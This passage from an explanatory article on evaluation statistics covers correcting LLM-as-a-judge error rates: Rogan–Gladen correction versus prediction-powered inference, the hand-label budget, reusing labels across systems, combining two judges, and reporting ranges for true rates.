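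*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives another example of how much hand labelling is needed. Its example judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If the judge marks 30% of a very large test set as correct, the Rogan–Gladen correction needs about 200 hand labels to give an interval less than 10 points wide.

They also work out when that correction is more precise than using the same hand labels directly for the test. If the judge is equally accurate on right and wrong answers, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the correction to be more precise at any accuracy of the tested system. None of seven recent judges was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

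### When the hand labels come from another system

Reusing old hand labels saves money, but the two corrections then rely on different assumptions. Suppose the old labels come from a system with a true rate of 10%, which the judge overestimated by 2.5 points. A new system has a true rate of 2% and a judged rate of 6.5%. Plain prediction-powered inference would subtract 2.5 points and report 4%, twice the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction would give 2% if the judge's error rates were the same for both systems.

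Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction for this reason. Relying on it is risky, however, when the judge's error rates differ between models, as they did sharply in Fiedler's biology results. Labeling a fresh random sample from each system avoids both assumptions, but comparing two systems then takes twice as many labels. In the biology case, prediction-powered inference with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when a judge is that poor, whichever correction is used.

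### Several judges and ranges

Running a second judge roughly doubles the cost of grading and shows whether a conclusion depends on the first judge. It can also reduce errors if the two judges make different mistakes. Suppose each catches 80% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of supported ones, and their mistakes are independent. Counting a claim as unsupported only when both flag it lowers the catch rate to 64% but cuts false flags to 0.25%. True rates of 2% and 10% would then appear as about 1.5% and 6.6%, which preserves most of the fivefold difference.

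Counting a claim as unsupported when either judge flags it would catch 96% of unsupported claims but wrongly flag nearly 10% of supported ones, so the system whose true rate is 2% would appear to have a rate of 11.5%. Judges trained on similar data probably share many mistakes, so requiring both to flag a claim is likely to help less than it would if their mistakes were independent, and it wouldn't help at all if they made exactly the same mistakes.

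Reporting a range for the true rate takes almost no extra work. Suppose an evaluator believes that the judge catches 70% to 90% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 3% to 7% of supported ones. If one system has an observed rate of 12.5%, its true rate is between about 7% and 14%. If another has an observed rate of 6.5%, its true rate is between 0% and about 5%. The ranges don't overlap, so the first system has the higher true rate. This holds even if the judge's error rates differ between the two systems, as long as both pairs stay within those limits.
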